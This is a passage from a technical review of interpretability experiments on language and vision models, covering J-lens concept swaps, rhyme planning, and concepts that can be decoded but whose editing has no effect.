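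The activation determines the strength of this edit, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a multiple, as they would with clamping. The edit shrinks as c_s approaches c_t and does nothing if they are equal.

J-lens vectors should be good at changing what the model says, because the method defines them by their effect on its output. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, the model chose soccer. After they swapped the soccer vector for the rugby vector, it said "Rugby". It would be more surprising if a swap produced the right answer for the new concept when that answer was neither of the swapped words.

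### Spiders, ants and fifty prompts

Gurnee and colleagues tested this with the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They swapped the coordinates of "spider" and "ant" at every token position, and the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

A repeat of the experiment used 50 two-step factual prompts, with each intermediate concept replaced by a random one from the same category. A swap succeeded if the right answer for the new concept became the model's most likely output. This happened in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With only 50 prompts, the difference between Haiku and the other two could be due to chance.

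These rates are good evidence that the concept is sufficient to redirect the answer, because each replacement predicts a particular new output. Gurnee and colleagues also tested necessity by deleting the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position, over a range of layers. To avoid deleting the answer itself, they spared the ten tokens the model was most likely to output. Sonnet normally answered almost all the two-step prompts correctly, but deletion over the widest range of layers reduced its accuracy nearly to zero. This shows that the model needs something in those directions, but not that it needs the intermediate concept, because the deletion can also remove concepts needed to understand the question.

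Another experiment makes it harder to argue that the replacement concept already contains the answer. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a history of choices between A and B that ended in A. They then told it that the result had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat or switch. The J-lens showed words like "repeat" after a happy result and "switch" after a sad one. When they swapped the two strategies, the model's choice changed from A to B after a happy result and from B to A after a sad one. "Switch" has no general connection with the letter B, so the model must have combined the new strategy with its previous choice.

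### Does the swap smuggle in the answer?

The objection is harder to dismiss for facts. The J-lens vector for "spider" might overlap with the one for "8", and the vector for "ant" with the one for "6". Swapping "spider" for "ant" could then insert a little of the new answer, so the model would not have to look up how many legs an ant has.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the intermediate swap worked only by inserting the answer. They also swapped the answers themselves, such as 8 and 6, and varied the layers at which they made each swap. If the intermediate swap only inserted the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier. They conclude that the model uses the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer.

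They also followed a calculation with two intermediate results in Opus 4.5. On "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the J-lens ranked 21 highest about 70% of the way through the network, then 42, then 49 in the last layers. Activation patching confirmed that these were the depths at which the intermediate results affected the answer.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, collects responses that Anthropic invited from outside researchers. In it, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind considers a subtler alternative. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might activate a general "Frenchness" because of the champagne and "capital city" because of the question. If the sum of the two is close to "Paris", the model can answer without identifying France.

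To see why a swap could still succeed, let f, z, k and p be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "French", "Chinese", "country" and "capital city". Suppose that

France = f + k, China = z + k, Paris = f + p, Beijing = z + p

The model's state is f + p, so it answers "Paris". Swapping France for China adds z − f, which changes the state to z + p, so the model answers "Beijing". The swap produces the predicted answer without a second reasoning step.

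However, swapping Paris for Beijing also adds z − f, so the two edits are identical and should work equally well at every layer. Nanda therefore considers this alternative unlikely, given the difference in depth. But when he replicated the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, the two swaps were about equally effective on some of the prompts he examined, so the alternative remains possible for those prompts.

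The timing result comes only from trials where the swaps succeeded, and a median can hide prompts on which the model took the shortcut. The pattern supports the two-step account, but it doesn't show that every successful swap worked this way.

### Which part of the representation matters?

The J-lens may capture only part of how the model represents an intermediate concept, so Gurnee and colleagues built a second representation without using the lens. For each concept, such as China, they averaged the model's activations over prompts that implied the concept through different clues and asked different questions about it. They then subtracted the average over all the concepts.

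They split the result into two parts. The first was a sum of 25 J-lens vectors with non-negative weights, chosen to match the representation as closely as possible. Such sums of a few J-lens vectors make up what the researchers call the *J-space*. The first part accounted for only about 10–15% of the representation's variance, and the second was everything left over. They then swapped each part separately on 90 two-step prompts.

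| What they swapped | New answer ranked first |
|---|---|
| The two concepts' J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part of the averaged representation | 61% |
| The rest of the averaged representation | 28% |
| The rest, with the concept's J-space coordinates held at their normal values | 6% |

The effect in the third row could come from a second, weaker route for the concept, or from later layers reading the concept from the rest of the representation and writing it back into the J-space. In the last row, the researchers prevented this rewriting by holding the J-space coordinates fixed, and most of the remaining effect disappeared. They infer that the J-space part carries most of the intermediate concept's influence on the answer, even though most of the variance is outside it.

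This follows partly from the choice of directions. The J-lens picks directions that affect the output, so the leftover part should have less effect. But unlike DAS, the J-lens was not fitted to these prompts or their new answers. The J-space part also comes from activations on ordinary prompts about the concept, so it varies with the concept on normal inputs, unlike the dormant direction in GPT-2.

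The 6% is less certain because the researchers held fixed the coordinates of all the words in the J-space part, not only the name of the concept. If "Beijing" is among the words for China, fixing its coordinate could block the new answer directly. The first row avoids this problem because the swap uses only the vectors for the two concept names. One could check the last row by repeating the test and leaving out every word that is also an answer.

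### One concept, several questions

If a model represents France as an intermediate concept, the same edit to that concept should change its answers to different questions about France. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Sonnet 4.5 by making the same swap, France for China, on prompts asking for the capital, the main language and the continent. The model answered "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia". This test changes what an operation applies to, whereas Quirke's transfer tests moved the operation itself.

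This makes it unlikely that the vector for China contains just one particular answer. The Frenchness explanation is harder to rule out, since Beijing and the Chinese language are both closely associated with China. Here the prompt also names the country, so the experiment tests whether several operations can use the same representation, not whether the model inferred France from a clue.

In the full experiment, the researchers used four kinds of concept (countries, months, animals and number words), with four questions about each kind and 12 swaps per question. The new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%. When they removed the old concept and added the new one at double the strength, the new answer ranked first in 101 trials, or 53%.

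Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Success depended on how closely the unedited activation matched the J-lens vector of the original concept, and this match was strongest for countries and weakest for number words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest two explanations for the poor results for number words. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the vectors for the number words.

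A simpler possible explanation for some failures is that the edit is too small. In the swap formula, c_s − c_t is usually small when the original concept's coordinate is small, so the edit hardly changes the activation. A failed swap may then be weak evidence about whether the model uses the concept. The 25 additional successes at double strength fit this explanation, although a stronger edit could also be overcoming a shortcut, as in the Dallas example. Telling these explanations apart would require making edits of the same size for every concept and checking that each edit actually replaces the original concept.

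The results also bear on the "global workspace" in the paper's title, a neuroscience theory in which information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Dehaene and colleagues disagree about how closely the model matches this theory. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop it, describe swapping conscious contents as an experiment that neuroscientists want to run but still cannot, and they consider the flexible use of one representation a close parallel. Other colleagues point out that broad influence on later computations is weaker than broadcast in the traditional theory, where every specialized module receives the information. The swaps' success rate of 40–53% fits the more cautious description, although the method may have caused some of the failures.

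### How often do models reason in two steps?

Earlier studies found less consistent evidence that models use the intermediate concept after recalling it. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Yang and colleagues tested the two steps separately on prompts such as one asking for the mother of the singer of "Superstition". They found substantial evidence that models recalled the intermediate, Stevie Wonder, but on average only moderate evidence that they used it to find the answer. Larger models were better at recalling the intermediate but not clearly better at using it.

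Biran and colleagues, in *Hopping Too Late* (2024), suggested that models sometimes fail because they begin the second step too late. The models they studied identified the intermediate concept in early layers, but by the time they began the second step, the remaining layers might no longer contain the necessary fact. To test this, they copied activations from later layers back into earlier ones. In up to 66% of the cases that a model had answered wrongly, at least one copy led to the correct answer. Trying many copies makes a success more likely, but the result suggests that some failures come from having too few layers left rather than from missing knowledge.

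Success on two-step questions was also far from universal in later models. Redwood Research tested Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4 without letting them write out their reasoning. Gemini answered 46% of two-step questions correctly and Opus 17%. When the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler, their scores rose to 60% and 31%. The filler contains no useful facts, but it gives the model more token positions at which to compute. On three-step questions, it raised Gemini's score from 18% to 34% and that of Opus from 5% to 7%. (The Gemini scores are less certain, because the model's reasoning can't be switched off and the test counted any answer that included reasoning as wrong.)

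These results don't conflict with the swap experiments, because Gurnee and colleagues used prompts that Sonnet almost always answered correctly. Their 70% success rate applies to problems the model can solve and doesn't measure how often it can solve them. The remaining 30% also isn't a measure of how often the model skips the intermediate step, since a swap can also fail when the model doesn't know the new fact or the edit is too weak.

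Other researchers can check these findings on open models, but not every check includes an intervention. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer published on Hugging Face, applied the J-lens to Gemma 3 4B on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 of 34 and ranked first at layers 22 to 24, before words such as "legs" ranked higher. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This confirms that the concept can be decoded in a small open model before the answer appears, but the readout can't show that Gemma uses it.

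Nanda's replication on Qwen included interventions, and he says it reproduced the paper's core claims. He regards the J-lens as an approximation, because many concepts don't correspond to a single token and averaging leaves noise in the vectors. He expects these errors to matter more for interventions than for reading, since an edit may remove only a fraction of the concept while adding the noise at full strength. Some of the failed swaps might therefore succeed with a more accurate vector.

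## Changing the planned word in a rhyming line

In the Dallas and spider examples, a hidden concept influenced the very next word. Rhyming couplets test whether a concept can guide a model further ahead, because the word that has to rhyme comes at the end of the second line. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two strategies. A model that *improvises* writes the line one word at a time and chooses a rhyme when it reaches the end. A model that *plans* chooses the last word beforehand and writes the rest of the line to lead up to it:

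improvisation: rhyme sound + earlier words → last word

planning: rhyme sound → planned word → earlier words and last word

If a model plans its rhymes, replacing the planned word before the line begins should change the last word, even when the earlier words in the line stay the same. If the model generates the whole line, the earlier words should also change to suit the new ending. A model that improvises has no planned word to replace, so an edit before the line could change the ending only by changing the required sound or the earlier words.

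### Rabbit, habit and green

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Important features in the attribution graph were active at the line-break token, before the second line began. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for two candidate words at that token, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected improvisation, with features for sound and meaning combining at the end of the second line to promote "rabbit".

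To test this, the researchers kept the second line fixed and looked only at the model's prediction for its last word. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem, editing one token at a time. The edit changed the predicted word only when they made it at the line break. If the "green" feature simply pushed the model to write "green" next, the edit should have worked best just before the last word, so the model seems to retrieve the planned word from the line break when it needs it. The "green" feature also activates on ordinary uses of the word, including misspellings, so it isn't specific to plans.

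The researchers then let the model rewrite the whole line. With the "rabbit" features suppressed, it wrote that the hunger "was a powerful habit". The graph for the word "like" in the original line suggests why the words before the rhyme changed too. The "rabbit" features had promoted features that precede comparisons, and a comparison suits "rabbit" better than "habit".

In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", where the earlier words clearly set up the ending. The setup is much weaker in "who tried to be helpful and green", from a poem about a bot. One "rabbit" injection produced a line ending in "hare", so the feature seems to represent the animal as well as the word.

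The 70% shows that the model often follows a word that researchers put at the line break, but not how often the model puts one there itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their dictionary lacked the right features or because the model doesn't always plan. The finding that only the line break matters comes from a single couplet.

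In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) also criticizes the experiments for not reporting steering strengths or baseline probabilities. The missing baseline probably matters little for "green", which would rarely end these lines by chance. The missing strengths matter more, because a very strong injection could make the model follow a word in a way it normally wouldn't.

### From "fight" to "light"

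In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to replace "fight" with "light" as the planned ending of a rhyming line. An earlier word also changed, from "coming" to "morning".

"Fight" and "light" rhyme, so swapping them changes the planned word but not the required sound. If the model had settled only on a sound, there would have been no particular word to swap. The change to "morning" is weaker evidence that the model works backward from the ending. The direction for "light" might promote a related word such as "morning" directly, and one example can't distinguish between these explanations.

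### What counts as planning

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) call something planning only if it has two effects. In *forward planning*, a representation causes the model to produce a particular word or concept later. In *backward planning*, the same representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for that word or concept. Suppose a model reads "The capital of Texas" and already represents "Austin". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" two words later, the model meets the condition for forward planning. It probably doesn't meet the condition for backward planning, because it would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

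Decoding a future word satisfies neither condition. If a model only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict many of its future outputs, even though counting this way needs no plan.

Hanna and Ameisen first tested planning over a very short distance, in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first. Only the largest model did this reliably, and the smallest ones always chose "a". Setting the features for the planned noun to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five helped models that had failed. Neither edit had much effect when the noun took "a", the more common article.

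The noun features raise the score for "an" largely through other features, such as those that promote an article. When the researchers repeated the edits with all other features frozen, the effects became much weaker. Qwen3 also matches "is" or "are" to a number it hasn't written yet, as in "there is 1". The researchers use this example to answer the objection that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word, because "there is 1" is harder to regard as one word.

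### Where open models keep the rhyme

Rhyming requires planning over a longer distance, and researchers disagree about how many models plan this way. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and called implicit planning universal. For a pair of rhymes such as "-ing" and "-ight", they computed the difference in average activations between first lines with each ending, then steered at a single token with 1.5 times that difference.

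Adding the vector at the last word of the first line worked in every model. The second line then ended in the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymes, except in two models that rhymed poorly even without the vector. Adding the vector at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

The result for the last word can't by itself distinguish planning from improvisation. If someone replaced "wing" with "light" in the prompt, even an improvising model would rhyme with "light" at the end of the next line. Editing the representation of "wing" may have the same effect. The result for the line break is more informative because the line break isn't the word the model has to rhyme with.

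Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two positions using probes and interventions. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word of the second line. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, the probes did clearly better at the line break than at the first word after it. They then took pairs of prompts whose first lines differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied activations from one run into the other. The table shows how often the second line rhymed with the last word of the other prompt's first line when they copied activations at all layers.

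| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, the rhyme can therefore be decoded at the line break but has no causal effect there. These models could still be planning the rhyme rather than improvising, with the plan stored at the last word of the first line instead.

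In Gemma-3-27B, information about the rhyme seems to move from the last word to the line break. Ma and Rui copied activations one layer at a time. Around layer 30, copying at the last word stopped changing the rhyme, while copying at the line break began to change it and succeeded in 63% of cases at layer 33. The loss of effect at the last word is good evidence that later layers normally get the rhyme from elsewhere, and don't just respond to the line break when someone edits it. Five attention heads carry most of the information. Copying only what they moved from the last word to the line break changed the rhyme in 57% of cases.

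These rates come from only five pairs of prompts, and the 63% has a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78%. They measure only the rhyme at the end of the line, so they don't show whether the line break holds a chosen word or just a sound, or whether it affects the words between it and the rhyme.

### Do the earlier words prepare for the rhyme?

Maar and colleagues tested for backward planning by removing the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then asking the model to complete what was left. If the second line leads up to its rhyme, the model should often complete it with a word that has the same rhyme, even without the first line. All the models did so more often than chance. They completed lines written under steering with the new rhyme about as often as they completed ordinary lines with the original rhyme. In the two Gemma models that could be steered at the line break,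 both steering positions gave comparable results.

The test may partly measure shared meaning between the two lines. A first line about a bird's wing tends to produce a second line about birds, which could well end in "sing" without any planning. Steering reduces this problem because the first line still favors the old rhyme. But "-ight" words include "light", "bright" and "night", so the steering vector may also carry some of their meaning. One steered line ended with a bird "bathed in a golden light".

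Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about Qwen3. In the larger models, features that detect that the second line is about to end make the model attend back to the end of the first. The model retrieves the rhyme's sound from there, then chooses a word. This is close to improvisation, although the model stored the sound in advance.

Suppressing the features for the original sound and amplifying those for another made the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models produce the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60% for the largest model. To test whether steering had also changed the earlier words to fit the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from lines written with and without steering and had the steered model complete both. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in each case, so the earlier words written under steering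 did not make that rhyme any more likely.

The two tests could give different results even on the same line. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the steering in place, so the model could still get the new rhyme from them. This may have hidden a small contribution from the other words. Maar and colleagues removed that source, but shared meaning could more easily explain their result. Repeating their test with words that share a topic but not a rhyme would help measure how much meaning contributes.

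Qwen3 showed some evidence of shorter-range planning. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word (such as "night") was active shortly before the model wrote that word (as in "in the night"). When Hanna and Ameisen used such features to steer the models on simple stories, larger models more often built a suitable phrase around the word. However, few outputs were coherent and also used the word in a context adapted to it, and the results depended on the steering strength.

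### An edit that changes the wrong word

Jacopin tried to reproduce the line-break result in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. He suppressed features for the natural rhyme and, at the line break, injected a feature for a word with a different rhyme. The models then wrote the next line. In one set of runs on Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" became the first word of 703 of 720 lines. A typical line was "Around the town, she went about", which still ends with the original rhyme, "about".

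The usual score, the number of lines ending in the injected word's rhyme group, would have been misleading because some of those lines merely repeated the injected word. That number rose from 21 without the edit to 38 with it, which looks like a small success for planning. When Jacopin excluded lines containing the injected word, the number fell from 17 to 0. He chose this stricter count after seeing the data, but six ways of counting led him to the same conclusion. None of the lines that Lindsey and colleagues published from their injections starts with the injected word, so this problem doesn't explain their examples.

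The way Jacopin chose features could explain the failure. He selected them by the words they promote, which favors features that influence the next word, whereas Lindsey and colleagues traced features back from a completed rhyme. Jacopin therefore ran another test on Gemma 2 2B that used no features. He copied the entire activation at the line break, at every layer, from a poem that differed only in the last word of its third line. The fourth line rhymed with that poem's word in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the edit, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The copied activations differed from the originals, so the line break carried some information about the word before it, but changing that information had no detectable effect on the rhyme.

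Jacopin describes the planning mechanism as "not recovered" in these models, rather than refuted. This fits Ma and Rui's finding of no effect at the line break in Gemma-3 models below 27 billion parameters. Scale alone doesn't explain the pattern. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model also showed almost no effect at the line break, but Maar and colleagues could steer the much smaller Gemma2 9B there.

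## Concepts that can be decoded but have no effect

In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, the rhyme can be decoded at the line break, but editing it there has almost no effect. Studies of other networks have found more concepts like this. As with erasure, a null result may only mean that the edit was too weak, came too late or missed another copy of the concept.

### When a null result counts

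In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) argues that a failed intervention supports only the verdict "not established", and only for the edit, place, strength and measure of behavior tested. To claim that a concept has no effect on a behavior, researchers should also show that their experiment would probably have detected one.

The most direct way is a *positive control*, which means making the same kind of edit to something known to affect the behavior. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) illustrates why this matters. The study trained SAEs on two Pythia models and labeled each feature with the next token most strongly associated with it. It then removed one feature at a time and checked whether this hurt predictions of that feature's token more than other predictions. This was true of 45% of 405 features, compared with 0.5% of control features that were about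 equally active.

The other 55% may not be inert. The study also removed directions that should affect the token, because they were derived from the gradient of the token's score. The test detected 90% of these directions in Pythia-160M, so it was fairly sensitive in that model. In Pythia-410M, removing them often had the wrong relative effect, so a feature's failure there is weak evidence that it is inert. The results also depended on the type of edit. When the researchers activated features where they are normally inactive, 65% had the expected effect.

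A null result is also more useful when it includes an upper limit on the effect that could have been missed. In one experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a model gave 0 truthful answers in 1,000 trials under steering. If the true rate were 0.3%, the probability of seeing none would be (1 − 0.003)^1000, or about 5%, so a higher rate is unlikely. But the rate was already 0 without steering, so the experiment could have detected only an increase.

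### Depth, distance and the matching bracket

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers on strings of balanced brackets, such as ([{}]). Each closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed bracket, called the *top of the stack*. *Depth* is the number of unclosed brackets at each position, so it runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in this string. *Distance* is the number of steps between two brackets in the tree that describes the nesting.

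The basic models had two layers with one attention head each, and learned strings with 20 types of bracket and a maximum nesting depth of 10. They were 98.2–100% accurate on closing brackets that came at least 10 positions after their matching opening brackets.

The researchers fitted probes for depth and distance to the output of the last layer. The predictions correlated with the true values at 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance. Distance can hardly be called decodable, since the probe's squared errors were larger than those from always guessing the average (R² = −0.17). The top of the stack can be read without a probe, because the second layer's head puts about 98% or more of its attention at a closing bracket on the matching opening bracket. A probe on the residual stream could also identify the top of the stack with 100% accuracy.

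Sharma and colleagues tested whether the model uses the concept by removing the probe directions from the residual stream or by blocking the head from attending to the matching bracket. The table shows how much each intervention changed accuracy on distant pairs.

| Edit | Change in accuracy | Change with a random counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Remove 2 distance directions | 0.0 points | −19.7 points |
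| Remove 8 distance directions | −1.5 points | −48.5 points |
| Remove 32 distance directions | −45.8 points | −75.1 points |
| Block attention to the matching bracket | −96.7 points | −1.4 points |

Removing the depth directions did not lower performance on harder versions of the task, with more bracket types or deeper nesting. The models therefore use attention to read the top of the stack, and can choose the right closing bracket without the depth directions or a few of the distance directions.

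The strongest evidence against the null result comes from the same paper. An attention head computes where to attend by comparing a *query* vector from the current token with *key* vectors from earlier tokens. When Sharma and colleagues removed 8 probe directions from the queries and keys, the share of attention on the matching bracket fell by an average of 0.78. They conclude that these directions help route attention. They don't report the effect of removing random directions from the queries and keys. That comparison would be useful because removing 8 random directions from the residual stream was very damaging.

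The two edits may have had such different effects because of timing. The head finds the matching bracket before the last layer produces its output, so if the researchers removed the directions from that output, the edit came too late to change where the head attends. Removing directions also did poorly on what amounts to a positive control. The models certainly use the top of the stack, yet removing the top-of-stack direction from the residual stream did far less damage than blocking attention.

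The null result for depth also covers only part of the task. At the maximum depth, the next bracket must be a closing one. The accuracy score covers only closing brackets, so it wouldn't show whether a model uses depth to follow this rule.

Sharma and colleagues repeated the attention test on simple sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject. Blocking the second layer's attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. In the fourth, accuracy collapsed only when they blocked the first layer's attention as well. Someone who had tested only the second layer of that model might have concluded that attention to the subject doesn't matter.

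### Counting objects in an image

A representation can also affect the output even when a probe recovers little from it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both kinds of mismatch between decodability and influence in one network. They fine-tuned a vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles in images with 1 to 10 objects, and it reached 100% accuracy. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and carries a token for each patch. An extra token, called CLS, collects information from the patches, and the network uses this token to produce its answer.

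The researchers trained linear probes to recover the number of objects in an image from single tokens, and copied tokens between images with different numbers of objects. In one experiment, one image contained objects A and B and the other contained only A. Copying A's token from the first image into the middle layers of the model's run on the second changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though the second image already contained A. The reverse copy changed the answer from 2 to 1.

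Copying object tokens changed the answer in layers where probes could recover the count from those tokens only weakly. In the final layers, the probes' accuracy rose above 90%, but copying object tokens no longer changed the answer. Probes could decode the count from the CLS token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying that token had the expected effect only in the final layers.

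Decoding in the middle layers may be weak partly because the probe had to choose the exact count from ten options, whereas copying a token only had to change the answer by one. A token that encoded only "there is another object" would do well on the copying test and badly on the probing test. This explanation fits the results with more objects, where copying the rectangle's token from an image with three objects raised the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3.

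A linear probe can also miss a concept that the network uses in nonlinear form. Suppose the concept x is 1 or −1, and r is 1 or −1 at random:

h1 = r, h2 = r × x, output = h1 × h2 = x

The average activation is (0, 0) for both values of x, so no linear probe has a lower average loss than a constant guess. Yet reversing the sign of h2 always reverses the output.

The evidence for the null result in the final layers is fairly strong, because the same kind of edit worked on the same images in earlier layers and the general pattern held on 20 pairs of images. The architecture guarantees part of the null result, since no information moves from the patch tokens to the CLS token after the last attention layer.

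The main doubt concerns the few layers before that. By then, the other object tokens and the background tokens also contained the count, and editing one object's tokens did not change them, so the CLS token might still have been collecting the count from all the patches together. Copying every patch token at once would test this.

The result for the CLS token in the middle layers is easier to explain away. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still moving information from the patches into the CLS token in these layers, so later layers could overwrite a copied count. This resembles self-repair. Holding the later layers' contributions fixed would test whether it happens.

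### Paper losses and realized losses

The next case concerns a language model's simulation of human choice. In studies of the *realization effect*, people who have lost money take more risk while the loss is still on paper, and less once they have settled it. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, looked for this distinction inside Gemma 3 4B, an open model. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in whether an outcome was pending or settled, and used 756 pairs to compute the difference in average activations at layer 18.

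The settled version extended further along this direction in 91.1% of 756 other pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 80.6% for 324 pairs in which the model was asked to choose a wager or investment. Among pairs that another language model had written, it was 92.9% for 28 ordinary pairs and 75.0% for 12 pairs about choices.

Walsh and Barkett then steered along the direction at the last token of 648 prompts. The model had to give a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. The average wager rose slightly with steering either way, by 7 to 15 francs toward "settled" and by 12 francs toward "open", whereas the effects should have been opposite if the direction controlled these choices. The median change was zero in every condition.

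The correlation between the representation and the choices also disappeared after adjustment for features of the prompts, such as the subject and the size of the amount. Across all prompts, an increase of one standard deviation along the direction predicted a wager 84 francs higher. After adjustment, the predicted increase was 5 francs and no longer significant.

The most serious objection is that the steering may have been too weak or in the wrong place. As a positive control, the researchers asked the model to label each outcome as "realized" or "paper". Steering toward "realized" raised the share of "realized" answers only from 14.0% to 19.8%, and steering the other way lowered it to 12.0%. Accuracy stayed near chance throughout. If an edit hardly changes the model's answer to a direct question about the concept, it isn't surprising that the edit also fails to change a wager. The control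 was also flawed, because some prompts contained the instructions twice and the researchers used a slightly different direction.

Walsh and Barkett argue that weak steering can't explain the null result, since even weak steering in opposite directions should produce opposite effects. This is only partly convincing, because a small reversal could be lost in the noise, especially as steering often made the model break the required answer format, and they report no confidence intervals. The choice of layer may also have mattered, since layer 18 is about halfway through the model, where Billa found that a similar method could not steer facts. They also edited only the last token, so later layers could still attend to earlier tokens that describe whether the loss was settled.

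It's also unclear whether the distinction affects Gemma's wagers without steering, because the unsteered results pool 25 models and don't match the human pattern. If changing the wording from "paper" to "realized" has little effect on Gemma's choices, the failure of steering to change them is weak evidence about whether the direction represents the distinction properly.

### A robot's progress through a task

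Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, studied π0.5, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. They looked for *task progress*, which they define as the share of time remaining:

progress label = 1 − t/T

Here t is the current time step and T is the length of a successful demonstration, so the label falls from 1 to 0. The paper distinguishes three levels of evidence that a model represents such a quantity.

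- *Weak decodability* means that a linear probe predicts the quantity on new examples of the kind it was trained on.
- *Strong decodability* means that the same probe, without retraining, gives the right value when the researcher changes an input on which the quantity depends.
- *Steerability* means that changing the activation to match a new value makes the model act as it would if that value were real.

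A probe on layer 0 of the language model inside π0.5 predicted task progress with an R² of 0.95, which passed the weak test, but it failed the strong test. Replacing "pear" with "apple" in an instruction to put the pear on a plate hardly changed the predicted progress, even though placing a pear isn't progress toward placing an apple. The probe had probably learned to estimate the time from the images.

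Bhardwaj and colleagues then trained a probe at layer 10 on both original and altered instructions, labeling every altered case as no progress. This probe responded correctly when the instruction changed, but its R² for ordinary progress was only 0.33. They count this as strong decodability, although their definition doesn't allow retraining. The probe may also have learned partly to detect a mismatch between the instruction and the images.

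For the steering test, they used the layer-0 probe. If w is the probe's vector of weights, the edit is

z′ = z + (new value − old value) × w / ‖w‖²

The smallest edit that raised the probe's progress value by 0.2 did not change the readings of probes on later layers. The robot's actions stayed far from the later actions in the demonstration that they were meant to match.

| Probe | Weak decodability | Strong decodability | Steerability |
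|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | Passed (R² = 0.95) | Failed | Failed |
| Layer 10 | Weaker (R² = 0.33) | Passed after retraining | Not tested |

The conclusion that task progress is strongly decodable but not steerable combines results from two probes, and the researchers steered only along the direction that had failed the language test. Readings at later layers also did not change, which suggests that the edit never gave those layers a new value for progress. If so, the experiment can't show whether those layers use progress to choose actions. Bhardwaj and colleagues call the negative result narrow because they tried only one direction, at one layer and one strength.

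There is a further problem with editing along a probe's weights, which can be good for reading a concept but bad for changing it. Suppose c is the concept and e is unrelated noise:

h1 = c + e, h2 = 0.1e, output = h1

The probe h1 − 10h2 recovers c exactly, because the noise cancels. Its weights are w = (1, −10), so ‖w‖² = 101. The edit that raises the probe's reading by 1 adds (1, −10)/101, or about (0.01, −0.10). This raises the output by only 0.01, whereas a real increase of 1 in c would raise it by 1. The experiment would show almost no effect even though the network uses the concept.

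A behavioral test in the same paper gives better evidence that π0.5 fails to use some information it has. When the researchers named a different object in the instruction, the robot still reached for the original one in all 10 trials. The layer-10 probe responds to such changes, so information about the instruction reaches the middle of the model. On this task, however, that information seems to have little influence on which object the robot picks up.

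### How strong are the four null results?

The table compares the evidence on each null result.

| Decodable concept | Did the same kind of edit work elsewhere? | Where researchers made the edit | Where another copy could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth and distance of brackets | Little effect on the top of the stack, which the models use | Residual stream; also queries and keys, where it had a large effect | Earlier in the residual stream |
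| Count in final-layer object tokens | Yes, in earlier layers | Every layer | Other patches and the CLS token |
| Whether a loss is settled | Weakly, in a flawed control | Layer 18, last token | Earlier tokens and other layers |
| Progress of a robot's task | No positive control | Layer 0, one direction | Later layers, where the readings didn't change |

Only the counting study has a clear positive control for its edit. Its object tokens are the best example here of a representation that has no effect, although the network does use the count, which by then is in the CLS token. The evidence on brackets shows the models can do without certain directions at one stage, but those directions may be useful earlier. The failed edits in the realization and robot studies don't settle whether the model uses the concept.

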